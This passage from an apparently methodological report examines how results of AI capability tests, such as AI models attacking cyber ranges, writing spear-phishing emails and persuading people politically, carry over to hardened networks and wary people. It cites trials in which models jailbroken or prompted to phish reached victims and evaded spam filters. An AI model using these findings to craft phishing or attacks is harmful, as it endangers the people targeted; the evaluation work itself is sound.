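In outcome modelling, the analyst instead uses the test results to fit a model that predicts success from a network's features, then applies it to every network in the target sample and averages the predictions. With only one yes-or-no feature, this also gives 26%. With many features, the two methods can give different estimates because each depends on a different model.

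Combined estimators use both models:

average of m(z) over the target sample + weighted average of (y − m(z)) over the tests

Here m(z) is the predicted success rate for a network with features z, and y is the actual result. Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives tight networks a success rate of 50%, which makes the first term 53%. The prediction is 30 points too high on the tight networks in the tests, and these have 90% of the weight. The second term therefore subtracts 27 points, and the estimate is again 26%. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, so the second term makes no difference. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of studies that use these methods, describes estimators of this kind that need only one of the two models to be right.

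### When the sites barely overlap

When overlap is poor, weighting relies on a few cases. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight, is a common measure of how much information remains. In the example it is about 25, so the 100 tests provide roughly as much information as 25 tests on networks drawn from the target population.

Analysts often trim extreme weights so that no single case counts for too much. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, which applies results from opioid-treatment trials to wider populations, used selection diagrams to choose the features for its weights and trimmed the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Trimming makes the estimate steadier but makes the weighted group less like the target population. If the testers attacked no tight networks, they have no results from such networks to weight.

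An outcome model still produces a prediction in that case, which can be misleading. Suppose an AI model's success rate falls from 90% on networks with no security controls to 65% on networks with five. A straight line and a logistic curve fitted through those two results differ by less than three percentage points between them. For a network with 15 controls, the line predicts 15% and the curve predicts 7%, and the tests can't show which is closer.

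A combined estimator is no better here because it corrects the outcome model's predictions by comparing them with actual results, and there are no results from networks like the untested ones.

### Job training in four places

*Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, 2005) checked predictions for four American job-training programmes from the 1980s, in Arkansas, Baltimore, San Diego and Virginia. All four randomly assigned people to training or a control group, but the programmes differed considerably. Arkansas spent $118 per trainee, mainly on group job search, while Baltimore spent $953 on a mix that included on-the-job training.

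The researchers dropped men, women without children and women with children under six, because some programmes had few or none of them. For each of the remaining women, they found the most similar woman at the other three sites, based on education, race, marriage, number of children and a year of past earnings. They then used a regression to correct for the remaining differences, including those in the local economy.

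The study predicted outcomes separately for controls and trainees. Controls received no training from the programme at any site, so a wrong prediction for them suggests unrecorded differences between the people or the local economies. If the predictions are right for controls but wrong for trainees, the programmes themselves probably differ.

Predictions were more accurate for women who had worked in the previous year. Among these women, the prediction for San Diego's controls missed first-year earnings by $181, or about 5%. Among women who hadn't worked, it missed by $285, or 28%. After Hotz and colleagues separated the two groups, adjusting for the other recorded features made little difference.

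A 5% error in predicted earnings can be large relative to the effect of training, which raised first-year earnings by an average of only about $80 across the four sites. The error doesn't affect the estimated effect if it is the same for trainees and controls, because it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's earnings from the other's. The published errors for women who hadn't recently worked show how often the errors cancelled out.

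| Site | Effect on first-year earnings implied by the other three sites | Effect the experiment found |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | $320 | $360 |
| Baltimore | $160 | $190 |
| Arkansas | About zero | $330 |
| Virginia | $260 | $70 |

The errors nearly cancelled in San Diego and Baltimore but not in Arkansas or Virginia. Each experiment's own margin of error was more than $200, so chance may explain some of the agreement and disagreement. Errors could cancel in the same way when predicting the uplift from an AI model. If a network has an unrecorded weakness that helps attackers equally with and without the model, both predicted success rates will be too low, but the predicted uplift may still be right.

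Combining several sites usually helped. When the researchers predicted the earnings of San Diego's controls who had recently worked, they missed by $1,278 using Arkansas alone and by $181 using the combined sites. But at all four sites, adding data on the local economy made the predictions worse for controls who hadn't recently worked. In Baltimore, the error grew from $122 to $523. Each site's predictions relied on only three other sites, too few to show how a local economy affects earnings.

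### Fertility and work in 142 censuses

*From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2018) used data from many more places. It drew on 142 censuses from 61 countries to measure how having two first children of the same sex affects whether mothers have a third child and, in most of the censuses, whether they work. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. In most countries chance decides which parents these are, so census records contain a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher assigns people to groups.

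Having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about 4 percentage points on average. The effect was close to zero in sub-Saharan Africa and tended to be larger in richer countries. When two countries had similar recorded features, one country's result predicted the other's with almost no error on average. But when they differed by one standard deviation in a feature such as education or income per person, the error was typically 5 to 10 percentage points, more than the average effect.

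Adjusting for features of the country reduced the errors far more than adjusting for features of individual women. For the effect on work, each woman's age and education and her husband's education hardly helped, while country-level features such as income and women's employment helped a great deal. Hotz and colleagues couldn't have found this with only four sites, and Allcott had a similar problem with his ten early sites.

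Predictions became reliable only after about 50 censuses had accumulated. Even with more than 100, the researchers' method would still have called for a new experiment to settle whether the effect in another country was above zero. Its prediction intervals almost always contained the actual result, but they were wide. Sampling error was tiny because the censuses covered about 10 million women, so the width came from differences between countries that the recorded features didn't explain.

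A country's own previous census did not always give the best prediction either. In the early years, the nearest other country often gave a better prediction than a rule that allowed the previous census, which was usually at least ten years old.

### Psychology experiments at 65 sites

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The projects included 680 studies at 65 sites and tested 25 hypotheses. Laboratories volunteered for one project, while the other invited laboratories with access to people for whom the original finding should hold.

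The researchers used each site to predict the result at every other site that had tested the same hypothesis. They adjusted for features such as age, gender, education, income and political views. About 95% of actual results should fall within 95% prediction intervals, but fewer did. The adjusted intervals sometimes did worse than intervals that assumed the sites were identical, because they understated the uncertainty that remained after adjustment.

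Jin and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

According to Jin and colleagues, *Assessing Methods for Generalizing Experimental Impact Estimates to Target Populations* (Kern, Stuart and colleagues, 2016) found that adjusted predictions were right on average across the sites of another study. This result seems more hopeful, but the two findings are compatible. If predictions are five points too high at half of the sites and five points too low at the rest, the average error is zero but every prediction is wrong. Predictions that are right on average may be good enough for a government planning a national programme, but not for a company that wants to know about its own network.

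Jin and colleagues also found a use for recorded features that explain little. The size of the recorded differences between two sites helped to predict how large the unexplained difference would be. They measured the recorded differences as

measured shift = √(average of d²)

where d is the difference between the two sites' averages for one feature, divided by that feature's standard deviation at the first site. They measured the unexplained difference in a similar way, by dividing it by s, the standard deviation of the individual results that the features didn't explain. In most comparisons, the unexplained shift was smaller than the measured one. An analyst can therefore use this prediction interval:

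adjusted prediction ± measured shift × s

If two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in age and 0.1 in education, the measured shift is √((0.09 + 0.01)/2), or about 0.22. If the adjusted prediction is an average score of 50 and s is 20, the interval runs from about 45.5 to 54.5. For most hypotheses, such intervals contained the actual result about 95% of the time and were much narrower than intervals based on the worst case.

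The researchers' explanation is that these sites differ because of many small accidents, which affect recorded and unrecorded features alike. If the recorded features have barely changed, the unrecorded ones probably haven't changed much either. They warn that this may not hold when the difference is deliberate, for example when one study recruits university students and the next only middle-aged people.

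Hardened networks are deliberately made different from easy ones, so this interval can't be trusted for predicting hardened results from easy ones. Suppose two ranges have the same number of machines and the same software, but only one has a security team. If the testers recorded only machines and software, the measured shift would be zero, and the method would predict no unexplained difference. The method might work better for two groups of ordinary companies not chosen for their security.

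### A rough local study or a rigorous distant one

The economists Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur argued in 2013 that a non-randomised study from the place of interest can be a better guide than a randomised experiment from elsewhere. Dehejia and colleagues report that Pritchett and Sandefur based this on about a dozen studies of class size and private schooling, where features of the economy or its institutions often mattered more than features of individual pupils.

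Whether they are right in a particular case depends on the sizes of two errors. The local study is biased by some amount b because nobody assigned people at random. The distant experiment is unbiased for its own site, but the sites differ. If the true results have a standard deviation of τ across sites, two randomly chosen sites typically differ by √2 × τ. So if both studies are large enough that sampling error is negligible, the local study is better when b is smaller than √2 × τ.

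For Opower's letters, τ was about 0.41 percentage points, so an experiment at one site would typically mispredict the saving at another by about 0.58 points. The before-and-after comparison without control groups was off by about 1.2 points, so an experiment at another site was more accurate.

Attack success rates may differ much more between networks. Suppose their standard deviation is 30 percentage points. The result of a rigorous test on one network would then typically differ from the rate on another by about 42 points. A test on the company's own network would be a better guide, even if its result were off by 20 points because staff let flagged attacks continue. Local incident records could still be a worse guide than the test on another network. In the earlier invented example, records that included only successful attacks overstated the success rate by 88 points.

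Tests on distant networks predict the company's result more accurately when there are more sites and better records. With the same spread between networks, the average of many networks would typically be off by 30 points instead of 42. If recorded features also explained half of the variance between networks, the error would fall to about 21 points, and the distant tests would predict nearly as well as the local one. These estimates don't apply if the distant networks are all easy targets and the company is hardened.

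### What testers can record about a network

A study and the site where its result will be used can differ in their subjects, setting, treatment or way of measuring the outcome, according to *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021). Most methods adjust only for differences in subjects and assume that everything else is the same. The Last Ones and Zero Energy differ in the attacker's starting position and the definition of success, as well as in the network.

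The features of a network fall into groups much like those in the field experiments.

| In the field experiments | On a network | How testers could record it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's age, education or past earnings | Each machine's software version, missing security updates and login rules | Scan the machines |
| A country's income or who owns a utility | How the network is divided, how many separate account systems it has, whether anyone is on duty at night | Review the design and ask the owner |
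| How carefully staff run a programme | How quickly responders read alerts, whether they recognise an attack, whether they may disconnect a machine without permission | Watch them respond to an attack |

Scanning more machines doesn't help with the second and third rows. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, which give about 20 observations of software versions but only one of network layout. For those two rows, the sample size is the number of networks, and the published results for GPT-5.6 Sol cover only three of AISI's ranges. Predicting attack results may take fewer sites than the 50 the fertility study needed, but three are too few to separate the effects of antivirus, network layout and a missing planted route.

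Irregular's 226 challenges allow a better test. Analysts could leave out one product at a time, predict its result from the results for the others using features such as product type and protections, and compare the prediction with the actual result. This would show how well adjustment works for differences in flaws and configuration, but not in defenders, because the challenges have none.

Responders' skill is the hardest feature to adjust for. Of the two organisations that CISA's red teams compromised, only one caught the initial intrusion. A dataset that recorded only whether an organisation had a security team would not have shown this difference.

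Among real companies, tight configurations and skilled responders tend to go together, so an analyst with results from many defended companies may be able to capture some of the effect of skill by adjusting for configuration. Adjusting for configuration cannot do this in ranges without defenders, where even tight configurations come with no responders. Analysts can still use sensitivity analysis to test how much an unrecorded difference would change the conclusion, but these ranges provide no evidence about how large the effect of responders is likely to be.

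## Do results on susceptible people carry over to wary ones?

Results on easily reached volunteers are a poor guide to how many wary people will fall for a fraud or change a political opinion. At work, the choice of message can affect how many employees are fooled far more than training does. In politics, the main obstacle may be getting people to listen at all.

Four things can harden people against such messages: training, experience of earlier attempts, filters that block messages, and competing information, such as an opponent's campaign. Training and experience may change how someone reacts to a message, while a filter only changes which messages they see.

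### Four phishing trials

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering each $5. An AI tool searched the web for information about its targets, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write tailored emails. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work, and 12% for an ordinary phishing email. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

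Older adults clicked much less in a later trial, although fraudsters often target them. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the number of emails sent.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university. These staff should have been harder targets, since the university ran regular phishing training and warned everyone about the exercise. About 10% of recipients clicked when an AI model had personalised the email, compared with about 4% for generic emails and 24% when a researcher had personalised it by hand.

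*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, studied training rather than AI. It analysed data on 19,789 employees from eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

### Why the click rates can't be compared directly

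| Trial | Who received the emails | What they expected | Emails | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers from around universities | Targeted marketing | One each, about research work in the AI and expert groups | People who clicked |
| Heiding and Lermen | Volunteers from seniors' groups | A study on emails | One to three each, from templates such as a free coffee offer | People who clicked at least once |
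| Czybik and colleagues | University staff, with no opt-out | A phishing exercise in the coming weeks | One each, such as a conference invitation or password reset | People who clicked |
| Ho and colleagues | Health system employees, with no opt-out | Occasional exercises on unknown dates | One a month, from ten workplace notices | Clicks per email |

These rates don't show that older people are warier than students. The students and researchers received an offer that suited their work, while the older volunteers received less personal emails, sometimes several within a few days. Heiding and Lermen think this, and knowing about the study, may have made their volunteers unusually cautious. The first trial's 54% is twelve times the older adults' 4.5% per email, but at UC San Diego Health, changing the email alone produced a seventeenfold difference.

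The comparison between AI and human writers did not carry over either. The two did equally well in the first trial, but at the German university the human did more than twice as well as the AI. The human experts in the first trial sent one email to their whole group, while the researcher in Germany looked up each person. The German trial also used small AI models that ran on the researchers' own hardware, so its 10% result may be well below what a stronger model would achieve.

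A click is only a step towards harm, since the person may still refuse to enter a password. None of the four trials tested whether people would enter one.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state which people, tasks and settings its findings cover. For the 54% figure, that would be university volunteers who expected marketing emails and received an offer related to their field.

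### Are trained staff harder targets?

Training made employees at UC San Diego Health only slightly harder to fool. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to five groups. Those in the control group who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw an error page, while those in the other groups saw one of four kinds of training page. Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates for the most and least successful emails differed by 29 points.

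Most employees paid little attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Earlier laboratory studies had found larger benefits, but their volunteers had agreed to spend time learning, in one case about 15 minutes. The benefit of training therefore didn't fully carry over from willing learners to busy employees.

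Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email than those who were given one but didn't finish it. The lesson may have helped, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because employees who completed a page of plain advice did no better afterwards than those who left it unfinished.

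In the trial, employees who had taken the required yearly security course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. An organisation's training records are therefore weak evidence that its staff are hard to fool. The trial doesn't show how trained staff compare with people who have never been trained, since even the control group had to take the course.

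Hundreds of employees who had avoided seven emails fell for the eighth, and 56% of all employees clicked at least once over the eight months. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each email, roughly two-thirds would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is not far below that, so the clicks did not come mainly from a small, gullible minority.

Even a wary workforce may not protect an organisation if the attacker needs only one person to make a mistake. Suppose an attacker sends 100 employees an email that fools just 1.8% of recipients, like the least successful one at UC San Diego Health. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is

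1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%

### Messages that never arrive

The click rates from both workplace trials are for emails that were guaranteed to get past the filters. Staff at each organisation had set the filters to let the test emails through, because they wanted to measure how people reacted.

In two of the months, staff at UC San Diego Health set up the exemption wrongly for one group of employees, and Microsoft's email system quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the health system receives about 30 million emails a month and that its email gateway blocks half of them.

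Personalised emails may be much harder to filter. When Czybik and colleagues checked their 3,949 emails against the German university's spam filter, it flagged one. They concluded that a filter can detect little from wording alone, although it could have recognised the sender names they reused.

A trial that bypasses filters can therefore miss the main advantage of AI-written messages. Suppose 10% of the people who receive either a template email or an AI-written one click on it, but a filter lets through 5% of the templates and 95% of the AI-written emails. Then 0.5% of the intended victims click on the template and 9.5% click on the AI-written email, though the two would look equally dangerous in a trial without the filter.

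### Persuading people who have agreed to listen

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in surveys. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The chatbots moved opinions towards the side they were assigned to argue by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive setup would move them by 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

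People who initially disagreed were no harder to persuade. The average effect on them was 15.2 points, perhaps because their views had more room to change. But no opponent answered the chatbot's arguments, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who hear both sides. The participants were also paid survey-takers who had passed a writing test. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which may be longer than most people are willing to discuss politics with a chatbot.

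*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos of people arguing for the same policies. In one survey, both raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models did better than standard campaign advertisements, but this evidence also comes from surveys.

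Political campaigns have had much less success outside surveys. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects on voters in general elections. These voters usually hear from several campaigns, and they may be more attached to a party than to an opinion about tuition fees. The review therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would fail to change opinions on a less familiar issue, but it is a good reason not to assume that opinion changes measured in surveys translate directly into votes.

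Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so even experts had little idea how to convert one effect into the other.

### How many people will listen?

To persuade someone, a campaign has to get their attention and then change their mind. Survey experiments mostly measure the second step, because the researchers pay people to take part. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research on online content has focused too much on the effect per person and too little on how many people see the content.

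Chen and colleagues tested the first step with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. It reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, a rate of about 0.88%. Suppose these users changed their minds as often as the survey participants did, and the advertisement had no effect on anyone else. The effect on everyone who saw it, about a month later, would be

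0.88% × 5 percentage points ≈ 0.044 percentage points

That is a net gain of about four supporters for every 10,000 people who saw the advertisement. The survey result alone would suggest 500.

The estimate may still be too high, because Chen and colleagues judged from the transcripts that the survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the people who came from Meta.

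Wary people may be less likely both to start a conversation and to change their minds during it. In an invented example, 2% of susceptible voters talk to a chatbot, and support rises by 10 percentage points among those who do. Only 0.2% of wary voters talk to it, and support among those who do rises by 2 points. Averaged over everyone in each group, support rises by 0.2 points among susceptible voters and 0.004 points among wary ones. The effect on susceptible voters is therefore five times as large among those who talk to the chatbot, but fifty times as large across the whole group. A survey that paid everyone to talk to the chatbot would show only the fivefold difference.

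The chance that people engage with an AI could rise quickly even if the AI became no more persuasive. A company that ran a popular chatbot, or someone who secretly gained control of it, wouldn't need to buy people's attention, because the chatbot's users would already be talking to it. The survey results would then be a better guide to the danger.

### Which differences can reweighting correct?

Reweighting can correct for a different mix of people if the trial included enough of each kind. The mix mattered in the German university trial. Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but they could personalise emails only for staff with information about them online. Most people who received generic emails had no such information online, and they clicked on those emails less often than staff who did.

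The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 staff who did have public information about them, and about 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation less than doubled the click rate. This estimate is rough because the comparison group is fairly small, but it compares similar people.

Reweighting can also adjust for a different mix of messages, but attackers choose the mix. If an attacker used the ten UC San Diego Health emails equally often, the average click rate would be about 13%. An attacker who knew which email worked best could send only that one and expect about 31%.

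Testers can measure filters without another trial on people by sending the same emails to test inboxes behind a working filter and recording what share arrives. They can then multiply that share by the click rate, provided the emails that arrive are about as convincing as those the filter stops.

Researchers need a new trial when the harder population has a defence that nobody in the original trial had. Volunteers who expect marketing emails can't represent finance staff who phone a supplier before paying an invoice, even if analysts reweight the results. An experiment in which people hear only a chatbot can't show how they would respond if a rival campaign answered it. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some participants to hear the rival's reply as well.

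Some workplace defences also protect people who are not wary. If one employee reports a phishing email, the security team may delete it from everyone's inbox before others open it. Trials that count only individual clicks miss this protection. To measure it, testers would have to leave the reporting system running and compare whole organisations, or at least departments that don't share a security team.

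## What extra data would justify a claim about hardened targets?

The extra data needed depends on how the hardened targets differ from the tested ones. If they only have a different mix of features, and the tests covered all of those features, a survey of that mix is enough. If they have defences that no tested target had, the claim needs tests of those defences. A claim about hardened targets in general also needs tests on many of them, chosen to represent the rest.

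### Matching the data to the difference

| How the hardened targets differ | Data that would resolve it |
|---|---|
| A different mix of features that the tests covered | A survey of the hardened targets' features |
| A defence that changes how attacks succeed | A trial that switches the defence on and off |
| A kind of target that the tests left out | A small trial on targets of that kind |
| An unknown amount of extra difficulty | Human experts and an older model attacking both groups |

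A survey takes little effort because nobody has to attack anything. In the earlier invented example, a model beat 80% of loosely configured networks and 20% of tight ones, and a tenth of the target population was loose. Surveying 100 randomly chosen companies would measure that tenth to within about 6 percentage points, which adds less than 4 points of uncertainty to the estimated success rate. Testing only 20 tight networks left a margin of about 16 points in the same estimate. Testers in that position should attack more tight networks before running a larger survey.

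When the mechanism changes, testers need an experiment in which they run the same model on the same network, switch one defence on or off at random, and change nothing else. AISI plans a similar test of the attacker's starting access. Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold.

These trials need the most runs where attacks seldom succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, testers need roughly this many attacks with the defence and the same number without it:

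n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a security team stops 60% of otherwise successful attacks. On easy networks, the team lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 32%, and a trial needs about 13 attacks with the team and 13 without it to detect the drop (at 80% power and a 5% two-sided significance level). On hardened networks, the rate falls from 20% to 8%, and the trial needs about 127 attacks in each group. Because a smaller trial is cheaper, testers have a financial reason to use easy targets even when they want to know about hardened ones.

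Testers also need several security teams, for the same reason that they need several networks. A single team facing all 127 attacks would learn from the early ones, and its results would provide little information about other teams.

Testers can study several defences in one trial by giving each version of the network a different combination. Three defences, each either on or off, make eight combinations. With ten runs on each combination, every defence is on in 40 runs and off in the other 40, so the same 80 runs test all three. Separate trials of the same size would take up to 240 runs and wouldn't show whether one defence works better alongside another.

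Missing overlap is the most serious gap, but even a small trial can greatly narrow the range of possible success rates. In the earlier example, half of the target population had live responders, and the overall success rate could be anywhere from 13% to 63%. If testers run the model against 20 randomly chosen networks from that half and it succeeds on two, its success rate there is probably between 1% and 32%, which puts the overall rate between about 14% and 29%. This range is nearly as narrow as the one from monotonicity, but it doesn't require assuming that defences never help an attacker.

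### Experts and older models as yardsticks

Testing the same attacker on easy and hardened targets can show how much harder the hardened ones are. AISI made the right kind of comparison in July 2026, when it ran seven models on an existing range and a new one.

Suppose an older model succeeds 80% of the time on an easy range and 30% on a hardened one. Its odds of success fall from 4 to about 0.43, a factor of 9.3. If a new model succeeds 95% of the time on the easy range, its odds there are 19. Dividing by 9.3 gives predicted odds of about 2 on the hardened range, which is a 67% success rate.

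Human experts' results provide a check on this prediction. If their success rate falls only from 90% to 70%, their odds fall by a factor of 3.9, and the same calculation predicts 83% for the new model. If the two predictions differed widely, that would suggest that the ranges test different skills, so that no single measure of difficulty applies to both.

A model can serve as a yardstick only if it sometimes succeeds on both groups of targets. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so it can't yet be used as one there. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, giving Sol more time and tokens on both ranges could make it a useful yardstick.

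### How many targets are enough?

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that run of successes would have only a 5% chance:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For n failures in a row, the upper bound is one minus this figure.

| Result | Quantity | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 successes in 12 runs on one range | Success rate on that range | Above 0.78 |
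| No successes in 12 runs on one range | Success rate on that range | Below 0.22 |
| 3 of 3 randomly drawn targets compromised | Share of targets the model can compromise | Above 0.37 |
| 10 of 10 randomly drawn targets compromised | Share of targets the model can compromise | Above 0.74 |
| 29 of 29 randomly drawn targets compromised | Share of targets the model can compromise | Above 0.90 |

The first row describes GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, and the second describes any model that fails there 12 times. A thousand more successes would raise the bound in the first row to 0.997, but they would all come from the same network. With only one network tested (n = 1), the lower bound on the share of networks the model can compromise is 0.05. Even that bound assumes the network was drawn at random from the target population, but AISI designed and built Zero Energy.

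Repeated runs help testers tell whether a model can compromise a particular target. If a model succeeds in 20% of runs on some network, five runs will all fail about a third of the time, and 14 runs will all fail about 4% of the time. Testers who try each target once and see no success may have been unlucky.

If a model fails on one target, testers need 46 targets instead of 29 to show that it can compromise at least 90% of targets. A stricter significance level also raises the number needed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. At that level, 12 successes in 12 runs would give a lower bound of only 0.64 on the success rate, and testers would need 51 successes on 51 targets to reach 0.90.

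### Choosing the targets

These bounds on the share of targets are valid only for a random sample. Testers need a list of the target population, such as every electricity company in a country, to draw the sample, and the owners' permission to test it. Refusals can undo much of the benefit of sampling at random. Suppose testers draw 40 companies, 29 agree, and the model compromises all 29. If the 11 that refused are all secure, the model can compromise only 73% of the 40.

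A small random sample can also miss an important group by chance. If a tenth of companies have a security team on duty at night, a random sample of ten will include none of them 35% of the time. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and drawing some targets from each.

The statistician Elizabeth Tipton, who works on generalising from experiments in schools, proposed in 2013 that researchers use cluster analysis to form strata of sites that are similar on many features. Within each stratum, researchers rank the sites by how close they are to the average and recruit from the top of the list. If a site refuses, they move to the next one, which is usually similar.

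Tipton also devised an index of how closely a sample resembles a population, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For one yes-or-no feature, it is the sum over both groups of √(share of the sample × share of the population). In the invented example, 80% of tested networks and 10% of the target population are loose, so the index is

√(0.8 × 0.1) + √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.71

Tipton regards a sample that scores above 0.9 on the index as about as good as a random sample, and a score below 0.5 as too low for a reliable generalisation. But the index covers only recorded features, a weakness it shares with Jin and colleagues' measured shift.

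Testers who can use only a few ranges may do better to choose them deliberately. Synthetic purposive sampling, a method developed by the political scientists Naoki Egami and Diana Da In Lee, selects sites so that a weighted average of them closely matches each site left out. Suppose three networks have 2, 6 and 10 security controls, and testers can attack two. They should choose those with 2 and 10, because the average of the two matches the third. If they choose those with 2 and 6, they have to extrapolate to the most heavily defended network.

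The method works less well for defences that are either present or absent. No real network is the average of one with a security team and one without, and the average of their results may not predict what happens at a company whose team works only office hours. The bounds in the table also don't apply to deliberately selected targets, because they require targets drawn at random.

The economist Michael Gechter and colleagues instead choose the sites whose results would most improve later policy decisions. To find them, an analyst models how effects probably vary between places and simulates experiments at different sites. Using data from South Asia, they found that choosing sites at random, or choosing those with the largest expected effects, led to much worse policies than choosing sites this way.

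If everyone expects a new AI model to beat an easy range, success there won't change any decision, which is a good argument against building another one. Choosing targets this way depends on the analyst's starting assumptions, however, and nobody has much data on how attack success varies between defended companies. A sensible compromise is to group targets by whether they have responders and how securely they are configured, then draw at random within each group.

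### How large a hidden difference would overturn the conclusion?

Even a good sample may differ from the target population in ways that nobody recorded. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst works out how large such a difference would have to be to change the conclusion. If an unrecorded feature changes the success rate by the same amount on every network, the error in the estimate is

(share of tests with the feature − share of target population with it) × change in success rate

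The first share is the share after the analyst has reweighted the tests to match the target population's recorded features.

Suppose a government will act if a model can beat at least 10% of hardened networks without responders, and the reweighted estimate is 26%. A hidden feature would overturn the decision only if it inflated that estimate by more than 16 percentage points. If the feature is an easy route that raises the success rate by 60 points, it would have to be about 27 points more common in the tests than in the target population. In the earlier example of unrecorded planted routes, the difference was 30 points, which put the true success rate at 8%, below the government's threshold. A feature that raised the success rate by only 10 points could not overturn the decision, even if every tested network had it and no network in the target population did.

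The analyst then has to judge whether a gap of 27 points is plausible, and can compare it with the gaps in recorded features. The share of loose networks already differs by 70 points between the tested networks and the target population, so a 27-point gap in an unrecorded feature would not be surprising.

The same approach works for defenders. The security team in the earlier example has a fixed chance of noticing an attack each hour. If it stops every attack it notices, it would need a 14% chance per hour to cut the success rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy (15.4 hours) to 10%. The model's quickest run, at just over five hours, would still succeed 45% of the time against such a team. Anyone who claims that a staffed company would be safe from this model has to believe its team would notice attacks at least that quickly. Testers could check this by measuring how long real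 teams take to notice an attack.

### Cost, secrecy and danger

Targets cost far more than runs. By Thesis9's account, the median cost of solving Zero Energy was about $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, whereas building the range took AISI five months. The number of runs per target that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is

√(cost of a target ÷ cost of a run × w ÷ σ²)

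where σ² is again the variance in success rates between targets, and w is the noise between runs on the same target. Suppose a run costs $168, the average success rate is 50%, and success rates vary between targets with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If a range costs $100,000 to build, testers should run the model about 33 times on each. A budget of $1 million then pays for nine ranges and gives a standard error of about 10 points. If testers can instead arrange access to existing systems for $2,000 each, they should run the model about five times on each, and the same budget covers about 350 systems with a standard error of about 2 points.

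AISI's free tool optstop helps with the runs by continuing to test where results are still uncertain and stopping where they are precise or stable enough. But it can't make up for a shortage of targets.

Copies of existing systems are probably the cheapest way to add realistic targets. AISI spent under £1,000 on tokens, not counting staff time, for its whole exercise on a staging copy of its research platform. Organisations that keep such copies may be better run than others, but the copies give testers configurations that nobody designed as a test.

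After Astra attacked a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked. It did so to protect systems that had not yet received a fix, according to its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That is a good reason, but outsiders need to know the configuration to judge how hardened a target was, and how testers chose the target to judge which population it represents. Testers could publish the selection rule, the number of targets they attempted and the number of failures without helping attackers. They could also give the full details to a government institute and publish them after owners have installed the fixes.

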